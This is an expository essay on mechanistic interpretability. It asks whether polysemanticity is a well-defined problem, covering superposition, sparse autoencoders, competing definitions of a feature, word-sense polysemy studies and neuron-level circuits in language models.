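# Whether polysemanticity is a well-defined problem to solve

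## Neurons, features and the assumption behind the problem

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single units in a neural network to respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One unit in an image classifier, for example, responds to both lipstick and wild boar. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by breaking it into parts people can understand. Researchers have mostly treated polysemanticity as a problem and built tools to solve it. This approach assumes that behind the mixed units there is a set of features, each with a single meaning, which a better method would reveal. It is still an open question whether such a set exists and whether there is only one.

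### Vectors, neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. For each input, one can treat the activations of a layer with 512 outputs as the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

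A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, so studying a neuron means tracking that coordinate's value as the inputs change. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. If those neurons have activations of 2 and 1, the value along the direction is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Each neuron is also a direction, with weight one on itself and zero on the rest, but nearly all directions combine several neurons.

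In some layers, neurons deserve no more attention than other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors by which a language model represents words. If you multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix and undo it in the weights that follow, the network computes the same outputs, so nothing in the layer singles out the axes. A ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues call the axes in that case a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture (or, in other cases, the training objective) treats them differently from other directions. It makes sense to ask what a single neuron means only in a layer with a privileged basis. Such a basis encourages features to align with neurons during training but does not guarantee that they will.

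### Neurons with several meanings

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for polysemantic neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an ImageNet image classifier. For each neuron, they took the 100 test images that activated it most strongly and cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron's activation. They used CLIP, a separate model, to measure how alike the crops were. Crops that fall into two well-separated groups suggest a neuron with two meanings. Neuron #1929 is a clear case, with lipstick in one group and boar in the other. Neuron #1506 is a milder case, responding to white spots either on dark round objects or on birds' wings. Other neurons in the layer have close to a single meaning, such as #1498, which responds to lines, and #712, which responds to the structure of coral.

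Language models have such neurons too, and some respond to stranger mixtures of inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to web servers.

These neurons make a network harder to interpret. When #1929 is active, researchers cannot tell from its activation alone whether the picture contains lipstick or a boar. Dreyer and colleagues point out that researchers can also miss a weaker meaning entirely when another dominates. The weights become ambiguous too. If two neurons have two meanings each, the weight between them has four possible readings, and a path through several layers has many more. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that researchers can usually understand a weight only if it connects two things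 they already understand.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons builds on a view about how networks represent information. A feature, provisionally, is a property of the input that the network represents; several stricter definitions compete. The linear representation hypothesis, in its simple form, is the claim that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

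h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, wᵢ the direction of feature i and xᵢ its strength. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The structure of the network is also a reason to expect roughly this, because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the input, but "linear" describes only the step from features to activations, and even there the word has more than one meaning.

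A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues is that networks nevertheless represent more features than a layer has dimensions, by letting the directions overlap. The smallest case with an instructive geometry has three features in two dimensions, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use it as a worked example in their survey. Place three directions of length one at 120° to one another:

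w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's readout is the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so a feature at full strength adds −0.5 to the readout of each of the others. This effect is called interference. A ReLU after the readout removes it, provided that only one feature is present.

| Features present (strength 1) | Activation vector | Readouts 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
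|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, recovery is exact. When two are present, each is recovered at half its strength. When all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

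Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that each of the three is present in 100 inputs out of 10,000, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third would lose that feature in all 100 inputs where it is present. Overlap therefore does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

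Elhage and colleagues found that small networks make this trade during training. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. They consider an equilateral triangle the best layout for three equally important and equally sparse features. To measure how much room a feature gets, they divide its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature's direction, including its own. For the triangle, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension per feature. Large spaces have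 far more room per dimension, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition makes mixed neurons unavoidable. In the triangle, the first coordinate takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, and the second takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87. No rotation can give each of the three features its own axis, because there are only two axes. But mixed neurons can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie along two axes and rotate them by 45°. Each coordinate then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back realigns them with the axes. Mixed neurons can also arise by chance from initialisation and training, even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Superposition is therefore one hypothesis about why an observed neuron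 is polysemantic.

The experimenters also made up the data for the toy experiments, so they knew from the start what the features were, which is not the case with real networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to them.

### What "solving" it meant

Elhage and colleagues defined a "solution to superposition" as any method that lets one list all the features of a model. With that list, one could in principle unfold the activations into those of a larger imaginary network with one neuron per feature. For safety reasons, they wanted to be confident that a model will never, say, deliberately deceive, which testing on examples cannot establish. A complete list of features might establish it, since one could check that no feature connected with deception takes part in certain computations.

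Bricken and colleagues saw three ways to find interpretable features: build models without superposition, decompose an ordinary model after training, or mix the two approaches. They tried the first and gave up on it for language models. Even when they forced a layer to have only one active neuron at a time, which rules superposition out, single neurons kept several meanings. They explain why with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the model predicts that word perfectly but can only narrow the next word to three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model can always narrow the next word to two options, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

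That left decomposition after training, and the main tool for it became the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of non-negative numbers fᵢ(x), one for each learned unit, or latent. Its decoder multiplies each number by that latent's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, together with a constant b:

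x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training penalises both the squared error in the reconstruction and the total of the fᵢ, and the second penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Some later designs instead keep the k largest values and discard the rest. The pressure towards zero is essential because, as Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) note in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could otherwise copy the coordinates across one by one and leave the other latents unused.

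Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and closely studied a dictionary with 4,096. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the latent was active. The most similar neuron responded to a mix of non-English languages. By 2024 Anthropic, the company behind this work, had scaled the method up to 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of these was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge.

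The goal had meanwhile shifted a little. Bricken and colleagues considered a decomposition good if a person can interpret when each feature is active, the feature's effects on later layers fit this interpretation, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. Two quite different dictionaries could pass all three tests. Requiring a complete list of *the* features is stricter, and the 2023 results did not settle whether any dictionary could meet that requirement. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although finding similar features in two separately trained models inclined them towards the former.

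### Four conditions

For the stronger demand to make sense, four things have to be true.

1. Meaning: "one meaning" has a definition that does not depend on the vocabulary of whoever is looking.
2. Existence: the network has a set of features that fit the definition.
3. Uniqueness: it has only one such set, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the features.
4. Recovery: some method can find the set from the network itself.

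Neuron #1506 shows why the condition on meaning matters. Dreyer and colleagues describe it in terms of white spots on two kinds of surface, while Solinsky and Pakhomov, discussing the same result, list clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The same neuron can have one, two or three meanings depending on the wording. If the count depends on which nouns come to mind, then calling a neuron "polysemantic" describes the person interpreting it as much as the network.

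Whether features exist as directions that add up depends on how the network works, and some of what it represents may not take this form. It also depends on how features are defined. Elhage and colleagues observe that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be.

The difficulty with uniqueness is visible in simple algebra. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures. Write c and r for the directions of cat and car, and x and y for their strengths. Then

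xc + yr = ½(x + y)(c + r) + ½(x − y)(c − r)

for all values of x and y. Both descriptions fit every activation vector perfectly, so adding up directions cannot by itself favour either. Sparsity can. A picture with a cat and no car needs one non-zero term on the left and two on the right. But if cats and cars always appeared together at equal strength, the right-hand side would be the shorter description. The preference for "cat" and "car" thus comes from the statistics of the data plus a decision to prefer short descriptions, and it is a further question when these fix a single answer.

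Recovering the features is a separate problem. Working out exactly which few features produced a given activation vector is computationally hard even when all the feature directions are known, and in a trained network they are not. Shi and colleagues distinguish between measuring the strengths of features whose directions are known and identifying the directions themselves.

One condition can fail without the others failing, except that a set of features must exist to be unique. A network might have exactly one set of features, some of which humans have no words for; Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding model that has discovered a chemical structure unknown to chemists. In a toy model, the true features exist because the experimenter put them there, but an autoencoder may still miss them. The most important case for the original hopes is the one where many sets of features exist.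 An autoencoder could then recover one of them, and researchers could use it to detect or change particular behaviours. Finding that no feature in that set has to do with deception would be much less useful, because another, equally good set might contain one that does.

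## What counts as one meaning

Elhage and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron as one that responds to a single feature. Applying these definitions requires deciding what a feature is, when two features are unrelated, and how strong an activation must be to count as a response. These decisions affect which neurons count as polysemantic.

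### Candidate definitions of a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses it for parts of the network on which a researcher can intervene, such as single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits. Elhage and colleagues instead start from properties of the input, such as the presence of a curve or a dog's snout. The definition of "polysemantic" needs this second sense, because a neuron responds to what is in the input. Elhage and colleagues consider three ways to make this sense precise, and each has trouble with some hard cases.

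The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Under this definition no neuron is polysemantic, because a neuron's activation is itself a function of the input and so counts as one feature. Neuron #1929 in ResNet-50, for example, would respond to the single feature "lipstick or boar". Elhage and colleagues find the definition too loose because the features they observe look like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data and recur across models.

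A narrower definition admits only properties that people can understand, but people understand properties at many levels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. Part of this disagreement is factual. If the unit doesn't respond to horses or whales, "mammal" is the wrong description. "Household pet" might fit better, which one could test with hamsters. But people who agree on which pictures activate the unit can still choose between one broad term and several narrow ones. The same choice comes up with sparse autoencoders, where a larger dictionary often splits one latent into several more specific ones.

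This definition also leaves out properties that people have no word for. To a chemist, a neuron for the undiscovered structure in the protein-folding example would seem to respond to unrelated molecules. Once someone discovered and named the structure, the neuron would change from polysemantic to monosemantic, even though nothing in the network had changed.

Elhage and colleagues prefer a third definition, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This covers the undiscovered structure, since a network can dedicate a neuron to a property that nobody has named. It might also settle whether lipstick and boar are separate features, if larger classifiers reliably have a separate neuron for each. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular. A neuron is dedicated to boars if it responds to boars and to nothing unrelated,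 which is what "monosemantic" was supposed to mean.

Defining a feature as a property that gets its own neuron in a network of some size is also hard to apply. Elhage and colleagues expect any given feature to get its own neuron eventually if features differ in importance, but they expect even arbitrarily large networks to keep many features in superposition. They consider the definition useful for curve detectors, which researchers find as single neurons in many models above a certain size, but unhelpful for features that researchers only suspect or observe in superposition. Methods for undoing superposition are meant to find these features. The definition also doesn't settle how general a property must be to count as one meaning. A large network could have one neuron for dogs and others for single breeds. All of these properties would then be features, and the dog neuron would respond to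 one of them or to dozens, depending on which ones we count.

### Unrelated by what standard

The "or" in "lipstick or boar" doesn't reliably show that the description combines two meanings, because whether a property is a compound depends on the terms one starts from. Suppose the basic terms for describing photographs are "contains an animal" (A) and "taken outdoors" (O), and Z means that exactly one of A and O holds. Z looks contrived, but someone who started with A and Z as basic terms could define O as "exactly one of A and Z holds", and to that person O would look contrived instead. This definition gives the right result for a photograph of a dog in a park, which has A and lacks Z and therefore counts as taken outdoors.

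Many everyday concepts are disjunctions too. A parent, for example, is a mother or a father. Lipstick and boar seem unrelated because they have so little in common, but judging that requires a measure of similarity. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, and another measure could group the images differently. Some researchers also argue that triggers people see as unrelated share a history in the network's training.

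What a neuron responds to also depends on which of its activations one examines. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran news articles in four categories through a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and recorded its neurons' activations. The categories tended to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation. For neuron 1525, articles near the middle of its range were about science and technology, those near the top leaned towards business, and those near the bottom mixed in world news and sport. Someone who looks only at the strongest activations would give this neuron a different meaning from someone who looks at typical ones.

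### Axes as well as words

Even if everyone agreed on the features, the number of meanings of a neuron would still depend on the axes, as the example of a 45° rotation showed. More generally, let two features with strengths x and y have perpendicular directions of length one, turned by an angle θ from the axes of two neurons:

h = x(cos θ, sin θ) + y(−sin θ, cos θ)

The activations of the two neurons are then

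h₁ = x cos θ − y sin θ

h₂ = x sin θ + y cos θ

At θ = 0, the first neuron equals x and the second equals y, so both are monosemantic. At 45°, they equal 0.71(x − y) and 0.71(x + y), and each depends equally on both features. Yet the features are as separate as before, because the dot product of h with the first feature's direction still gives x, whatever y is. At 10°, the second neuron is 0.17x + 0.98y, and whether it counts as responding to the first feature depends on the threshold.

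In Elhage and colleagues' formal test, a representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. Here WᵀW is the identity matrix for every angle θ, so there is no superposition, even at 45°. For three features in two dimensions, WᵀW is a three-by-three matrix of rank at most two, so it has no inverse and the representation is in superposition.

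The angle changes only how the features lie relative to the neurons, so "polysemantic" describes a relation between features and a set of axes. In a layer with a privileged basis, the architecture supplies the axes, so the relation reflects something about the network. In a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, no operation singles out the axes, so we should expect coordinates to mix features.

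Layers that end in a ReLU are a partial exception, because their activations cannot be negative. If each feature can occur alone and an empty input gives all zeros, the feature directions have no negative entries. Two such directions are perpendicular only if no neuron has a nonzero entry in both, so perpendicular features guarantee monosemantic neurons. But features can be recoverable without being perpendicular. With the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the neurons are h₁ = x + 0.5y and h₂ = 0.5x + y. Both are polysemantic, yet (4/3)h₁ − (2/3)h₂ recovers x exactly. Again there is no superposition, because there are only as many features as neurons.

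### One word with two senses

Words with several senses give researchers a way to measure how much the choice of vocabulary matters. A neuron that fires for a bank that lends money and for the bank of a river is responding to two unrelated concepts or to one word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to find out how much apparent polysemanticity is of this kind. They took 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses from SemCor, a collection of English text in which human annotators marked the senses of words. They ran the sentences through nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters and compared the neurons' activations at the word in question. Their sentence pairs were of four kinds, illustrated here with "bank":

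| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (lender) and a synonym | "bank" (lender) and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, neuron activations overlapped more for the same word in different senses than for synonyms. If neurons responded mainly to concepts, synonyms would produce more overlap. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average cosine similarity of the activations was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

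Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the gap between the two extreme conditions (same word and meaning, different word and meaning). If word form adds a to the overlap and meaning adds b, the ratio is (a − b)/(a + b). The ratio for LLaMA-2-70B is 0.45, so word form accounts for about 73% of the combined contribution. In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form's share falls from 87% to about 65%.

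Part of this result is unsurprising, because the comparison is made at the position where the word itself enters the network. The ratio is already 0.71 in GPT-2's raw word embeddings, before any layer has run. It is barely higher in the first layer and falls to 0.63 in the second. These figures are consistent with a network that starts from the word and gradually separates its senses, but has not fully separated them by the last layer.

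Ait Hou and Hwa also applied standard polysemanticity scores to their data. Among the pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word form. This figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words, and they say it does not measure how inflated such scores are in general. When they corrected the scores for word form in GPT-2, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons were no longer flagged. They call this a conservative lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word. The share of neurons could also be much smaller than the share of pairs because a neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" may fire for something else too, and so stay flagged.

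The same ambiguity arises in sparse autoencoders. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the latents active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same proportions. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such latents are monosemantic for a word form and not for a concept.

Their most striking example does not fit this conclusion well. Latent #5132 in one GPT-2 dictionary responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". These words share no form, so the latent cannot be a detector for any one of them. It is active on 47.5% of all inputs, and a latent active that often will fail to distinguish the senses of many words whatever it represents. Responding equally to a word's different senses is therefore not enough to show that a latent encodes the word.

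### A causal definition

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give more formal definitions. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. They call a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. They define a feature as a part of the network, specifically a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

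The causal requirement improves on "responds". It excludes a neuron that fires for boars but whose activation has no effect on later layers. It could also change whether a neuron counts as polysemantic between two senses of a word. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of selected GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text worse. For neurons selective for one sense of a word, this raised perplexity on sentences with that sense by 0.55 or 2.62, depending on the sense, and changed it by at most 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons that did not distinguish the senses, the changes were −0.07 and +0.17. If these changes are too small to count as an influence, such neurons are not polysemantic between the two senses, however strongly they fire for both. But the measurements are noisy. Replacing the activations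 of randomly chosen neurons changed perplexity by −0.64 on the same sentences where the selective neurons produced the smaller change of 0.55.

With its causal requirement, the definition can confirm that a direction is a feature for some concept, but it does not single out a set of concepts for the network. Barez and colleagues replace "unrelated" with "distinct", which is a weaker condition. Cats and dogs are distinct concepts, so a unit for mammals that influences what the model says about both would be polysemantic. Their example of an easily interpreted neuron fires for the word "blue", which can name a colour or a mood. They also caution that a structure that passes the causal test may be only one of several ways the network represents the concept.

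### What researchers measure instead

Dravid and colleagues use approximate measures of monosemanticity, rather than a fixed formal definition, to compare groups of neurons. They note that judgements of monosemanticity depend on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and the level of detail. Their main group consists of neurons whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models.

For language models, one method compares each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and calculates the excess kurtosis of these similarities. A high value means that the neuron promotes or suppresses a few tokens much more strongly than the rest. The calculation does not use the tokens' meanings, so ten names of colours could give the same value as five colours and five terms from web programming.

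For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most strongly. It also saw maps of where in each image the activation occurred. The prompt set a generous standard for "one meaning" by telling GPT-5.4 to accept textures, abstract concepts and patterns that are hard to name. When the number of images was varied from 2 to 50, the share of neurons that passed fell as GPT-5.4 saw more images, but the gap between recurring neurons and the others stayed about the same. The comparison between the groups is therefore much more reliable than a figure such as "60% of these neurons are monosemantic", which would mean little on its own.

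Dravid and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that its descriptions capture something about the neurons. But prediction is a poor test of monosemanticity, because a judge who had noticed both lipstick and boar could predict neuron #1929's activations very well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes the same objection to automated interpretability scores, which rate how well a written explanation fits a latent. A latent with five unrelated concepts can score as well as a latent with one if the explanation lists all five.

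Other measures use a dataset's labels as the possible meanings. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated for more than one label. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, more than 60% of GPT-2's top neurons for one label were also top neurons for the other. A neuron that responded to discussion of films, whether favourable or not, would count as polysemantic on this test, although it has an obvious single meaning. The neurons in this study are also coordinates of hidden states between layers, where the architecture gives no reason to expect features to align with individual coordinates.

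*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither concept labels nor a separate model to judge similarity. The score therefore doesn't depend on concepts someone else has defined, but any coherence score still needs a rule for which inputs belong together.

### Relative or indeterminate

The number of meanings a unit has is relative but not arbitrary, just as the number of books in a library depends on whether we count titles or copies. Once we fix a collection of inputs, an activation threshold and a vocabulary, we can define the number exactly, as the fewest terms from the vocabulary that together cover every input that activates the unit above the threshold and no others.

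A unit that is active on exactly the cats and dogs in a collection of animal photographs has two meanings in a vocabulary of species and may have dozens in a vocabulary of breeds. It has one if the vocabulary includes "household pet" and the collection contains no other pets. If the only term is "mammal" and the collection includes horses, the meanings cannot be counted, because the vocabulary cannot describe the unit. Two researchers who get different numbers can trace the difference to their inputs, threshold or terms.

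*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that philosophy can help distinguish real empirical obstacles from artefacts of how we explain a model. If a unit is polysemantic only because someone counted each species as a separate meaning, its polysemanticity is an artefact, and choosing different terms removes it. Renaming helps less with neuron #1929, which responds to both lipstick and boar. We can call "lipstick or boar" one meaning, but a later layer still can't distinguish the two using that neuron alone.

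Indeterminacy is a more serious problem. Finding a network's own features requires saying how many meanings a unit has for the network, without relying on the researcher's vocabulary. Something about the network or its data would have to favour one vocabulary over the others, which is possible. If later layers always used a direction for dogs and never used directions for single breeds, that would be a reason to prefer "dog" that did not depend on anyone's interests. But if two vocabularies described the activations equally well and equally briefly, and led to the same predictions about every intervention, no further measurement could favour either of them. It would then be indeterminate which one contains the network's real features.

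The examples about mammals, species, words and senses don't show indeterminacy, because each has an answer once someone says which terms to use.

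## Neurons reconsidered as units

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Some counted the neurons a model needs for a task, which is a question about sparsity. Others asked how well a short description fits each neuron, which is closer to a question about meaning.

### A circuit made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for the network's behaviour on a particular task. Each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP computes a long list of numbers, applies a nonlinear operation to each one separately, multiplies the list by a matrix called the down projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues call the numbers before the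 down projection the MLP activations and those after it the MLP outputs.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders had used the MLP outputs rather than the activations, which put neurons at a disadvantage. The nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis, but the down projection then mixes them. Suppose one neuron detects plural subjects. Its activation is a single number, but it changes the outputs by that number times a fixed vector with thousands of entries. A circuit built from output coordinates would need many of them to preserve this one neuron's effect. In the experiments, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs.

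The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Harder sentences have another noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do". A logit is the number a model assigns to a possible next word before it converts these numbers to probabilities. The score m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested the selection on 40 other pairs.

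To select neurons, they needed an estimate of how much each one affects the score. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. It measures the slope of the score at each step and multiplies the average slope by the total change. This is slow, and the estimates are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues got better results with a method called RelP, which computes a single slope in a linearised copy of the model. The copy holds some quantities, such as the attention weights, fixed at their values for the current sentence, so its output on that sentence does not change. The attribution of a neuron with activation v is then

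attribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x is the original sentence and x′ is the sentence with the number changed. The neurons with the highest attributions form the circuit. The linearised copy only helps to choose them, and all the tests use the original model.

The tests replace activations with their averages over a dataset, which removes whatever they told the model about the particular sentence. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit C keeps its real activations:

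faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average score of the full model and m(∅) is the score when every unit is set to its average value. Completeness uses the same formula but sets the circuit's units to their average values and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so lower is better. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model's logit for the right verb is 4 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and the two are equal when every unit is averaged. If the circuit by itself gives a difference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives a difference of 0.2, completeness is 0.05.

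Arora and colleagues report in their abstract that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on this task. In their detailed results, about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. These counts treat the same neuron at different word positions as separate neurons. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no sparser. The latents had kept a small advantage when researchers searched for circuits with integrated gradients, so part of the apparent benefit of dictionaries came from the search method.

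### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using the chat version of the same model. To answer this one, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. The method found 257 neurons with high attributions for this question. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions, which another team had generated automatically, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same groups in 2025 in a different model, using learned units instead of neurons.

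Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. One neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that these neurons do roughly what their labels describe.

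It is weaker evidence about what each neuron means. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mostly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is about words ending in "un". Both can contribute to the answer "Austin" without meaning Dallas or Austin. The 23 neurons are also under a tenth of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense.

A sparse circuit shows that one task needs few neurons, whereas monosemanticity concerns what a neuron does across all tasks. The lipstick-and-boar neuron in ResNet-50 could belong to a small, faithful and complete circuit for recognising boars, and its response to lipstick would never show up if the test images contained no lipstick. The agreement result does count against the idea that models spread every concept evenly over thousands of neurons. If grammatical number were stored that way, 200 neurons could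 not carry nearly all of the effect.

### Recursive generalization

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and was previously at OpenAI, where he started a project to explain neurons automatically.

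His explanation for neurons that look polysemantic is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something closely related, then to something related to that. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings. Superposition could produce a similar-looking neuron, but by combining things that really are unrelated.

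The two explanations lead to different expectations about small networks. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones have coarser neurons instead. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has several for different kinds of car. He also reports that after improving the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

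Cammarata also reinterprets a famous neuron in the original InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The description "cat or car" would not have predicted these responses, so the new description is testably better. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

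Recursive generalization can explain too much, because enough small steps can connect almost anything to anything. It is informative about a neuron only if researchers can find the intermediate steps in snapshots from training. Cammarata says he has followed neurons through training and found the pattern everywhere he looked. Even when the steps are well documented, the result may not function as one meaning in the network. Later layers can usually treat "diy" and "do it yourself" alike because they mean the same thing, but a long enough chain could end in something that later layers need to distinguish from its starting point.

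### What the percentages count

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Unlike ReLU neurons, the neurons in this model can have negative activations, and each sign can have its own job. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each, even though the neuron itself has two.

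Cammarata warns against reading the figures too precisely, because they depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool also listed unrelated functions for this neuron, but many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the text before each activation.

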